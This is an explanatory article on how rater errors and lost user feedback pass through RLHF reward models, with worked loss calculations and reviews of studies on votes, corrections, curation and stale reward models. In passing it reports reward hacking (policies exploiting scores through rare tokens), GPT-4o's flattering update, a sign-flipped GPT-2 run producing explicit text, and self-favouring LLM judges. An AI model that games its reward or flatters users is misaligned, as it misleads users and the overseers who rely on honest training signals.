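# Rater errors and lost feedback in reward models: what reaches training and what later models learn

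## How does a human judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or grade the answers, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can give any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT, and it is still one of several stages in training current assistants.

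Chat models are trained on a reward model's scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can fairly easily tell a better answer from a worse one. A person's judgement therefore reaches the chat model only through those scores. If people make mistakes, the scores may reflect them. A sound correction can also fail to change the scores, and the next model then trains as if nobody had made it.

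### One rejected answer, from click to score

Suppose someone asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, and the model drafts two answers. One gives Canberra in a single line, and the other gives Sydney in three confident paragraphs with headings. A rater (anyone whose judgement may be used in training, whether a paid annotator or a user) picks the short one.

The training data now includes a preference pair: the prompt, the two answers, and a label marking the one the rater chose. The standard format has no field for the rater's reason. The label is also purely relative. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one. If both answers had named a wrong city, the label would still have marked one of them as chosen.

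The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. In the common recipe, which Lambert sets out in the RLHF Book, engineers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into one number, r. Training adjusts the network until these numbers fit the labels. The usual link between numbers and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

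P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here its input is the reward gap, which is answer A's score minus answer B's score for the same prompt, and its output is the predicted probability that the rater chooses A. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Because predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every score would not change them, so a score of 4 means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

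For each pair, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model already scores the Canberra answer one point above the Sydney answer, which means it gives a probability of 0.73 to the rater picking Canberra. If the rater does pick Canberra, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater picks Sydney, the loss is 1.31. The gradient on the scores is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so it is 0.27 for a Canberra label and 0.73 for a Sydney label. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them most, which is useful when the label corrects an error but harmful when it is a misclick.

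Engineers commonly train the reward model on each pair only once, to avoid overfitting. They then measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) observes that the Bradley-Terry model was developed around matches between players, while preference data compares only a limited number of answers, and those sparsely. To help explain why the model still works, the paper gives a mathematical result on how fast Bradley-Terry reward models built on deep networks converge. In practice, a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared by their resemblance to answers that have been compared. When the Sydney answer loses some score, so do answers that the network represents in a similar way. These may be other answers that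 name Sydney or other long answers with headings, depending on the rest of the pairs.

The single number also has to represent accuracy, tone, length and safety. Lambert acknowledges in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* that people's preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one.

### From the score to the next model

Reinforcement learning is the classic way of using the scores. The policy, which is the field's word for the language model in training, writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, boils the update down to a product of two things: the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that an answer becomes more likely, and a number for how good that answer was, typically relative to the average. A positive number makes the answer more likely and a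 negative one makes it less likely. No person looks at these answers. The loop can run for thousands or millions of batches with the reward model standing in for the rater, and a policy under that much pressure tends to find text that scores well for bad reasons, such as rare tokens (fragments of words) whose repetition happens to raise the score. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, of which they keep a frozen copy:

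total reward = r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

Here π(answer) is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, π_start(answer) is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

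In a commercial model, r is seldom the output of a single reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company's reward signals have to cover: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the trained model's behaviour. So even when a reward model has learned a rater's judgement accurately, that judgement is weighed against other scores.

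Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's parameters. The model drafts N answers to a prompt, say sixteen, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A user would see the Sydney answer only if it scored higher than the other fifteen, but the model is still just as likely to write it, and generating each reply takes sixteen times as much compute. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, which does change its parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the book edition of the same text, calls this variant rejection sampling.

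Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that best trades reward against the drift penalty has an exact formula, and one can run the formula backwards to read a reward off any policy. That reward is β · log(π(answer) / π_start(answer)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so drops out when one subtracts the scores of two answers. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

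loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)))

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. Engineers can compute every term from the preference pairs and two copies of the language model, so the Canberra pair acts on the policy directly. Plain DPO generates no new answers during training, so the policy gets feedback only on the answers in the pairs. A separate reward model can keep scoring new answers as the policy changes.

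### What a comparison, a correction and a thumbs-down contain

The pipeline above assumes tidy comparisons, which mostly come from paid annotators who work through a vendor and follow long written instructions. Their interface often asks how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early work, for example, used an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a binary label for the reward model. An annotator who finds the Sydney answer disastrous therefore produces the same label as one who finds it marginally worse. The label records how someone working under guidelines ordered two answers, but Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow those guidelines or their own values.

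A written correction contains more information than a preference label. "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" shows both what is wrong and how to fix it. But the pairwise loss accepts only two answers and a label, so it can't use the correction directly. A person or program first has to produce a corrected answer, then either pair it with the original or add it to the examples that the model imitates in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. Researchers have also built methods that learn directly from written feedback, and others that learn from marks on individual tokens. Lambert counts both among the approaches that the field has explored in less detail. They provide a richer signal but require a more complicated setup to collect the data.

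User signals are the reactions that a product records during ordinary use. Some products show two answers side by side and ask which is better, which yields a preference pair. A thumbs-down rates only one answer, so it fits the pairwise loss only after someone pairs that answer with another. Algorithms such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) accept these one-sided labels as they are. Users also give implicit signals without being asked for a verdict, such as requesting a new draft, closing the tab or typing something angry. These are harder to interpret. For example, a user may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed.

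Some companies train on such signals, while others use them only to compare models, and it is hard to tell from the outside which a company does. OpenAI has said that an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

### Learned reward models in 2026

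Developers now use other sources of reward alongside reward models fitted to human comparisons. When a program can decide whether an answer is right, they use its result as the reward. The program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or check that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. In the RLHF Book, Lambert describes this as the newest type of post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant) and notes that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power for frontier models. A program could also check the answer to the Australian question by looking for the word Canberra, but it could not check whether the reply was kind to a nervous student.

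For judgements of that sort, a language model can stand in for the rater. Developers prompt this model, called an LLM judge, to compare or grade answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 7*, from a 2026 course on post-training, that people first argued over whether AI feedback worked well, and that it eventually became the default. Much of the reason is cost. He estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. However, researchers have found LLM judges inconsistent and inclined to favour text that they generated themselves.

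Rubrics are meant to make the judge's task more definite. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a rubric breaks the desired behaviour into separate criteria, often written for one particular prompt, and an LLM judge checks the answer against them. The combined results serve as the reward for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can verify correctness. Researchers are still working out how best to build these scorers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) concerns rubric judges with access to tools, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) concerns the supervision of reward models that write out their evaluations.

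Human comparisons are still in use. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that in some later studies the best mix sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact proportions in the latest models. The scorer is also distinct from the source of its labels, since a Bradley-Terry reward model can learn from an LLM judge's labels as readily as from a person's. It then learns the judge's mistakes instead of the rater's.

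The same lecture repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. This seems to understate the bias in human labels, since Lambert's own chapter on preference data lists several biases that models learn from them.

### Random errors, systematic errors and lost feedback

A random error is a wrong label whose direction does not depend on the content of the answers. For example, the rater means to choose Canberra but hits the wrong button. On the next prompt, the same slip might equally favour a short answer over a long one, or a true answer over a false one. The flip rate is the share of labels that such slips reverse. A moderate flip rate mostly shrinks the reward gaps between answers without changing which answer scores higher.

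A systematic error is a mistake that raters make repeatedly, in the same direction, on answers of a certain kind. For example, raters who don't know the capitals of many countries might keep choosing the long answer with headings because it looks like the work of someone who does. Lambert lists length and formatting among the known biases, along with agreement with the user's opinions and too much weight on an answer's opening words. Labels of this kind are consistent with one another, and the pairs alone can't be used to distinguish them from a real preference for long answers.

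Lost feedback is a correction or vote that does not change the scores used in training. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user presses thumbs-down and types that the capital is Canberra. The remark goes into a log, but nobody turns it into a preference pair, so the reward model scores the next policy's answers as if the user had said nothing. Every label in the training set may still be correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the loss.

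## Where are downvotes and corrections lost before they reach the reward model?

Before a reward model can learn from feedback in a chat product, a user has to react, someone has to turn the reaction into a training example, and the example has to be kept when the dataset is cleaned. Every step removes some feedback, mostly for sensible reasons.

### Few faults get a vote at all

A thumbs-down button collects feedback only if the user presses it. In Microsoft's guideline for product designers, *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, the user starts the exchange. If a model says that Sydney is Australia's capital, a user who notices the mistake gains little from pressing the button, because they have to ask again to get the right city. A user who doesn't notice has no reason to press it. So the most convincing wrong answers probably get the fewest downvotes. Meta researchers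 who tried to train on heart reactions found that those were rare too.

Some companies use the votes they do receive only to compare models. A small calculation shows how thin the signal can get even where votes go into training. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers and 0.5% of them contain a certain fault, which makes 5,000 faulty answers. Users downvote 1% of those:

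1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 50 votes

The company also holds 500,000 preference pairs from paid annotators. Even if every vote became a pair, there would be one pair from a vote for every 10,000 from annotators. If three later steps each kept half of what reached them, about six votes would remain.

The 50 votes also arrive mixed with other complaints. Suppose users downvote 0.2% of the 995,000 answers without the fault because they found them too long or disliked the tone. That adds 1,990 votes, so an engineer who reads a hundred random downvotes should expect to find the fault two or three times and could easily miss the pattern. If the next model makes the mistake half as often, there will be half as many votes to reveal it.

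### A thumbs-down has no better answer attached

An engineer could turn a thumbs-down into a preference pair by finding an upvoted answer to the same prompt, but few prompts recur word for word except the most common questions. Otherwise, the engineer has to generate a new answer and have someone check it. If the new answer makes the same mistake, the pair records a preference for one wrong answer over another.

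A reward model may learn the wrong thing even when an answer that drew a complaint is paired with a better one. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used logs of real conversations, many with older, weaker models. They took 1,000 answers that users had complained about in their next message and 1,000 answers drawn at random, and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the same requests. On one of their two collections of logs, a reward model preferred the new answer for 86% of the requests with complaints and 88% of the random ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote better answers than the older models whether or not the user had complained. A pair built this way therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two models, and the user's complaint does little more than select the prompt.

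Engineers can avoid the pairing step with KTO, the algorithm that accepts one-sided labels. Liu and colleagues tried it on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using praise and complaints that a program had found in the logs. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, rose from 3.09 to between 3.88 and 5.08, depending on which logs it learned from. Vicuna's score on that test hardly changed, and its score on the harder WildBench fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3. These labels came from chat messages rather than a button, so the result may not carry over to votes, but it suggests that saving one-sided labels is not enough to make them useful. Part of the problem, the researchers found when they read the logs, was that users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused.

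### What curation removes

Teams rarely train on everything they collect. They sample, remove very long or incomplete records, and balance the topics. Companies publish little about how they do this with user votes, so public datasets have to serve as examples. *UltraFeedback* (2023) presents one of the most widely used. Its ratings come from GPT-4 instead of people, but its cleaning steps are typical.

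*MAPES* (2026), a paper on training on several values at once, gives exact counts for one such cleaning. The researchers started from a binarised version of the dataset, which keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt and includes separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following.

| Step | Pairs left |
| --- | --- |
| Keep pairs with complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen answer and at most 6,000 tokens | 43,080 |
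| Drop pairs in which the chosen answer leads on none of the four ratings | 37,663 |
| Set aside a random 2,000 for validation | 35,663 |
| Cut each of the four groups to the size of the smallest | 21,828 |

About half of the 43,080 pairs reached training. The balancing step removed 13,835 pairs that had nothing wrong with them, far more than the 5,417 dropped because the chosen answer didn't lead on any attribute. This choice makes sense because the method needed groups of equal size, but a rare and valuable correction in the largest group, helpfulness, would have had only about a 40% chance of being kept.

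Other filters discard feedback based on its content. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints from real conversations and asked a language model whether each one would improve the answer for anybody who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the complaint is fair, but other people who ask for a pasta recipe may want meat. The model kept only 47.9% of the complaints. The filter seems reasonably accurate, since a human annotator who reviewed 165 of the model's verdicts found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong, and could not judge the others.

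Ties are usually lost as well, since the standard loss takes only a chosen and a rejected answer. If raters find a plain answer and a version of it with headings equally good, for example, the reward gap between them should be close to zero. Without the ties, the reward model trains only on pairs where a rater had a preference, and gets less evidence that headings don't matter.

Filtering out choices that raters disagree on can remove even more data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their paid raters on 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the summary choices. If they had kept only the choices on which researcher and rater agreed, they would have discarded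 more than half of the data for both tasks.

Some of that disagreement comes from inattention, and raters can even fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the answer they chose. But Ziegler and colleagues point out that many of their questions had no clear right answer, especially when the texts were similar. Texts may also be similar when one contains a subtle factual error, such as a wrong date, so a filter for agreement is likely to remove comparisons with subtle faults more often than those with obvious ones. Majority voting can also discard correct ratings. If three of five raters prefer a confident answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the other two know it is wrong, the dataset records the Sydney answer as the better one.

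### Sixteen ratings become one label

A single preference label per prompt also leaves out much of the feedback in UltraFeedback. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 wrote a critique of every answer and rated it on four qualities, giving sixteen ratings per prompt. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the common binarised version uses the highest-scored answer as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. It therefore keeps only one of the six possible comparisons between the four answers.

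Combining the ratings can also hide a serious fault. In an invented example, the Sydney answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for honesty, 5 for following instructions and 1 for truthfulness, an average of 4. A drier answer that names Canberra gets 4, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.75. The rater spotted the error and gave the lowest possible truthfulness score, but the Sydney answer is still labeled as better.

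*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, tested what the single label in UltraFeedback stands for by scoring 500 randomly drawn pairs with three other reward models. Two general-purpose models preferred the chosen answer in 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a model trained on separate safety data preferred it in only 45.2%. The researchers conclude that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal notion of quality.

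The 45.2% agreement is 226 pairs out of 500, where chance would give about 250, and the p-value of 0.033 is not strong evidence of a real difference. Many of the prompts presumably raise no safety question, and on those a safety score may be close to arbitrary, which would pull the agreement towards 50%. The result is better evidence that the labels contain little information about safety than that they favour unsafe answers. Binarisation is not the only cause. GPT-4 never rated safety, so keeping all four ratings would not have supplied that information.

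### Software that turned low ratings into high ones

A software error can push scores in the wrong direction, whereas a lost vote leaves them unchanged. Argilla, which makes a tool for reviewing datasets, found such an error while preparing data for a chat model named Notus. When the team sorted the UltraFeedback answers by overall score, they found bad answers at the top. GPT-4 had correctly judged these answers to be bad and written highly negative critiques, but the dataset stored most of the answers with a score of 10, the highest possible.

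Binarisation makes this worse because the highest-scored answer becomes the chosen one, so a bad answer with a false 10 is almost certain to be chosen. The binarised version also leaves out the critiques, which revealed the error. Someone who had only the finished pairs would have seen a bad answer marked as chosen and might have blamed a careless rater.

The team identified hundreds of examples affected by this bug at first and had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 when it published the notice. If each comes from a different prompt, the bug affects about 3% of the 64,000 prompts.

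The second figure is much larger. In a later edit to the model card, the Hugging Face user dvilasuero reports that the chosen answer differs in about 50% of cases in the team's new version of the dataset. The team made that version by replacing the overall score with the average of the ratings for the separate qualities, not by correcting the false scores. Two ways of scoring can easily lead to different chosen answers even when neither contains errors. An error in about 3% of the prompts can't account for a change in half of them, so most of the 50% must come from the new way of scoring.

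Notus, a model trained on the new labels, beat the comparable Zephyr-7B-beta on a chat benchmark. This suggests the new labels were better overall, but it doesn't show how much harm the bug had done. dvilasuero left open whether the overall score or the averaged ratings would work better once the false scores were fixed.

An older and more famous reversal happened a step later, between the reward model and the policy. In 2019 the team of Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI was training GPT-2, a language model of the time, to continue texts in a positive tone. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) recounts that a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy ended up behaving as if its target were

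total reward = −r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

The first term now rewarded whatever the raters disliked most, while the second still kept the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. OpenAI called the output "maximally bad". The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

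The raters had done their job in this case, and the reward model had learned from them. The better it had learned what they objected to, the more reliably the policy could produce it. Checking the labels would not have caught the bug, but looking at a few outputs during training would have. OpenAI suggested letting raters halt training when they see something badly wrong, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the line.

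### Do written corrections help?

When a user types that Australia's capital is Canberra, the correction identifies the error and gives the right answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't do. In 2019, OpenAI proposed that raters could describe the problems in a summary or suggest a correction, as well as compare summaries. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

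Users often react to a model's answers without being asked. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. In 30 of the 34 conversations from WildChat, a log of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT models, the user's second message reacted to the first answer. Most reactions were negative. People rephrased the request, asked for clarification, or said that something was wrong, sometimes giving the right answer. People who continue a conversation are not typical of all users, since a satisfied user may simply leave.

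These remarks are mixed in with ordinary chat, so a program has to find them, and more feedback is lost at this step. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to do it. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Two research groups disagree about how useful users' remarks are once they have been found. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint, one from the request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. When given the complaint, it preferred the answer that used the complaint in 48% of cases. When given only the original request, as a reward model normally is, it preferred that answer in 19% of cases.

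The group then fine-tuned the two 7B models on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations each time. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks:

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
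| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of four comparisons on the short questions of MT-Bench but hurt in all four on the longer, more complex tasks of WildBench. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests spell out exactly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

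Both models in the study were small, and the program that selected the complaints was unreliable, so some of the noise may come from the selection rather than the users. GPT-4 also graded both benchmarks, though the second group doubts whether language models can recognise a repaired answer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, without any training, whether a model fixes more faults when it can read the complaint. They used 1,000 cases from real conversations and 2,000 synthetic ones. To make the synthetic cases, they took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model damage each one in four ways, for instance by swapping a name or deleting a crucial detail, so that the proper repair was known. Two models then tried to improve each answer, once with the complaint and once without it. An LLM judge that could see the complaint decided whether the fault was gone.

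On the real conversations, the complaint raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini-3-Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B. On the synthetic cases, it raised the rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the smaller. A complaint that only called the answer wrong, which conveys about as much as a thumbs-down, added 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller, while one that explained the fix added 9 and 32.

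The researchers next showed a judge the two improved answers, but not the complaint, and asked which was better. They looked at cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the fault, so the right choice was clear. On real conversations, the judge picked the repaired answer in 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 cases for the smaller one.

The judge can detect such faults. It chose the original answer over a damaged but otherwise identical copy at least 96% of the time. But a model that revises without a complaint tends to polish the style and structure, while one that has a complaint changes more of the content. When the two answers differ in many ways, the judge seems to give too much weight to style and structure.

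The figures of 34% and 54% are less reliable than they look because they depend on the first judge's verdict that one answer had fixed the fault and the other had not. Human annotators checked a sample of those verdicts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 on the synthetic cases but only 0.24 on the real ones. On real conversations, the first judge could also check only whether an answer had addressed the complaint, not whether it was correct. Its mistakes also tend to be concentrated in the pairs used for these figures, because if two answers are equally good and the judge wrongly fails one, the pair counts as having a clear winner. Some of the second judge's apparent errors may therefore be the first judge's. There are no human verdicts on the pairs to check this against, because the annotators found long technical answers too hard to compare.

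The synthetic cases are better evidence, and they show a milder version of the same problem. The judge picked the repaired answer in 54.6% of 205 cases for the larger model and 80.8% of 574 cases for the smaller one. So the judge's blind spot seems to exist, but its size in real conversations is uncertain.

The two studies found similar results but interpreted them differently. In both, a scorer that had not read the complaint tended to prefer the answer written without it. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the feedback is noisy, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues took it as a sign that the scorer is biased. The rise from 19% to 48% when the reward model could read the complaint gives some support to the bias explanation. But 48% still shows no advantage for answers written with the complaint, and the losses on WildBench came from models trained on the new answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues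 expect their finding to hold in training too, but they did not test this.

A company that uses an LLM judge to sort rewritten answers risks reversing corrections as well as losing them. The judge preferred the unrepaired answer in 62.8% of those 215 real cases and in 39% of the more trustworthy synthetic ones. If those verdicts were turned into preference pairs, each would teach the reward model to favour the fault that the user had explained.

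## Why can feedback enter the training data and still not change the scores?

Suppose a complaint about the Sydney answer gets through collection and cleaning and enters the dataset as a preference pair with Canberra as the chosen answer. The next model may still train on the same scores. The reward model in use may have been trained before the complaint arrived. A much larger number of older labels may favour answers like the Sydney one. Or the reward model may be unable to distinguish the corrected case from cases where the older labels were right.

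### Reward models go out of date

A reward model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so new pairs don't affect its scores until engineers train it again. The policy then needs further training against the new scores.

Some projects never use the human labels in their data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training language models, takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. The recipe deliberately avoids new annotation, and an existing open reward model scores all the new answers. Reversing every human label in the project's copy of HH-RLHF would not change any of those scores. A project's data files can therefore contain human feedback that the policy doesn't learn from.

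*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how reward models age. It describes how Meta trains the chat models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, the team went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle, it deployed a chat model, sampled conversations, had annotators compare replies, trained new reward models on the comparisons, and used those to train the next chat model.

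The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. For static comparisons, they read an existing conversation and judged possible final replies. For interactive comparisons, they chatted with the character and judged its replies turn by turn. The team then tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons. Each model had trained on all the data up to its date. The cells show pairwise accuracy in per cent, first on static and then on interactive comparisons.

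| Reward model trained on data up to | Batch of 23 Sept 2024 | Batch of 18 Oct | Batch of 18 Nov | Batch of 29 Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

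On static comparisons, the models scored about 55% to 62% on later batches, and 72% to 74% on a batch once their training data included it. On interactive comparisons, they scored little better than chance on later batches, and 61% to 67% on a batch once it was in their training data. Adding new data barely reduced accuracy on the older batches.

The September model's accuracy dropped on the first new data and then stayed about the same, so it was no worse on the December batch than on the October one. This pattern suggests retraining whenever a new batch arrives, and in any case before the next policy starts training, rather than when the model reaches a certain age. Meta's batches were 25 to 41 days apart, and a model even one batch behind lost most of its advantage over chance.

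Other products may need to retrain less often, because what people find engaging in a character can change with the product, while a fact such as Australia's capital stays the same from month to month. Each batch may also have its own patterns, such as the phrasing of the chat models that annotators were judging at the time, and a reward model could gain accuracy by learning them. It is unclear from the table's description whether the test pairs were separate from the training pairs. If they weren't, some of the jump may not be real. Raters also change. The participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) did not hold stable preferences over time.

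A reward model can also go out of date even when raters' tastes stay the same, because the policy starts to write different answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers gives inconsistent estimates for a later policy, which means they would not converge on the right values even with more data of the same kind. The paper proposes retraining the reward model after every few policy updates, giving more weight to old pairs that resemble what the policy now writes. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but it can't account for new complaints because it reuses old labels.

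In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic updated its chat models about once a week for five weeks and collected new labels from raters on their answers, partly so that the reward model would stay accurate as the answers improved.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared training a reward model once on all the data with retraining it after every 25,600 choices and adjusting it after every 64. They report that shorter intervals help, but that retraining from scratch each time soon takes too much computation, so their fastest schedule only adjusts the existing models. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what one-off training achieved with 200,000. Frequent updates explain only part of this gain, since the method also picked the pairs about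 which the reward model was most uncertain. The rater was a reward model with fixed preferences, so the experiment measures the benefit of keeping up with a changing policy, not with changing users.

### Fifty corrections against 450 older labels

Even after the reward model is retrained on the corrections, there may be too few of them to change a ranking. Suppose a dataset has 500 pairs in which one answer has headings and the other is plain, but the two are otherwise equally good. Raters chose the answer with headings in the 450 older pairs, while users who had asked a short factual question chose the plain answer in the 50 new ones.

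If the reward model treats all these cases as alike, it can fit only one reward gap, g, which is the plain answer's score minus the other answer's score. The total loss is

loss(g) = −50 · log σ(g) − 450 · log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest where the two groups of labels pull equally hard:

50 · (1 − σ(g)) = 450 · σ(g)

This gives σ(g) = 50/500 = 0.1, so the fitted log-odds for the correction are g = ln(50/450), or about −2.2. The reward model predicts a 10% chance that a rater will pick the plain answer, and it scores the plain answer 2.2 points lower even on the 50 prompts where users asked for it. Without the corrections, the gap would have been larger, but they didn't change which answer scores higher, so a policy trained on these scores will keep adding headings. The reward model's pairwise accuracy on the 500 pairs is still 90%.

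Engineers could repeat each correction in the training data to give it more weight, or the reward model might learn to treat short factual questions as a separate context. Suppose 20 of the 450 older labels also came from short factual questions.

| Treatment of the corrections | Labels for plain | Labels for headings | Fitted gap | Predicted chance of plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases alike | 50 | 450 | −2.2 | 10% |
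| All cases alike, corrections repeated 4 times | 200 | 450 | −0.8 | 31% |
| All cases alike, corrections repeated 10 times | 500 | 450 | +0.1 | 53% |
| Short factual questions separate | 50 | 20 | +0.9 | 71% |

Ten repetitions of the corrections are enough to reverse the ranking, but they reverse it on every prompt, including those where raters had good reason to want headings. With separate contexts, the same 50 corrections determine the ranking where they apply, and the other 430 older labels keep headings ranked higher elsewhere.

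Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of an update on an older pair that carries over to the corrected cases. It is 1 if the model treats them as alike and 0 if it keeps them separate. At the start of training, when all gaps are zero, each label pulls with a force of one half. The corrections then pull with 50 × 0.5 = 25, and the older labels pull the other way with 450 × 0.5 × s = 225s. The first step therefore moves the scores toward the corrections only if s is below 1/9. Later the corrections pull harder relative to the older labels, since labels that contradict the current scores pull hardest. But with a single pass over the data, training may end before the corrections overcome the older labels' effect.

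In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft had GPT-4o mini label a quarter of HH-RLHF and trained a reward model on those labels, which reached 75.0% accuracy. In each of five rounds, they used the reward model's scores to find pairs that the LLM had probably mislabelled, and replaced the labels on 4% of the sample with human ones. Accuracy rose only to 75.8%, compared with 75.7% in a run with no human labels. When they also repeated each human label four times and left out the more doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached 87.7%. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy was 76.0% without these two changes and 83.7% with them.

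This looks like outvoting, but the researchers switched off repetition and cleaning together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate test, repetition helped in the early rounds, but less repetition worked better later, and eightfold repetition gave poorer results. Removing wrong labels probably accounts for much of the gain.

### Can the model tell the corrected case apart?

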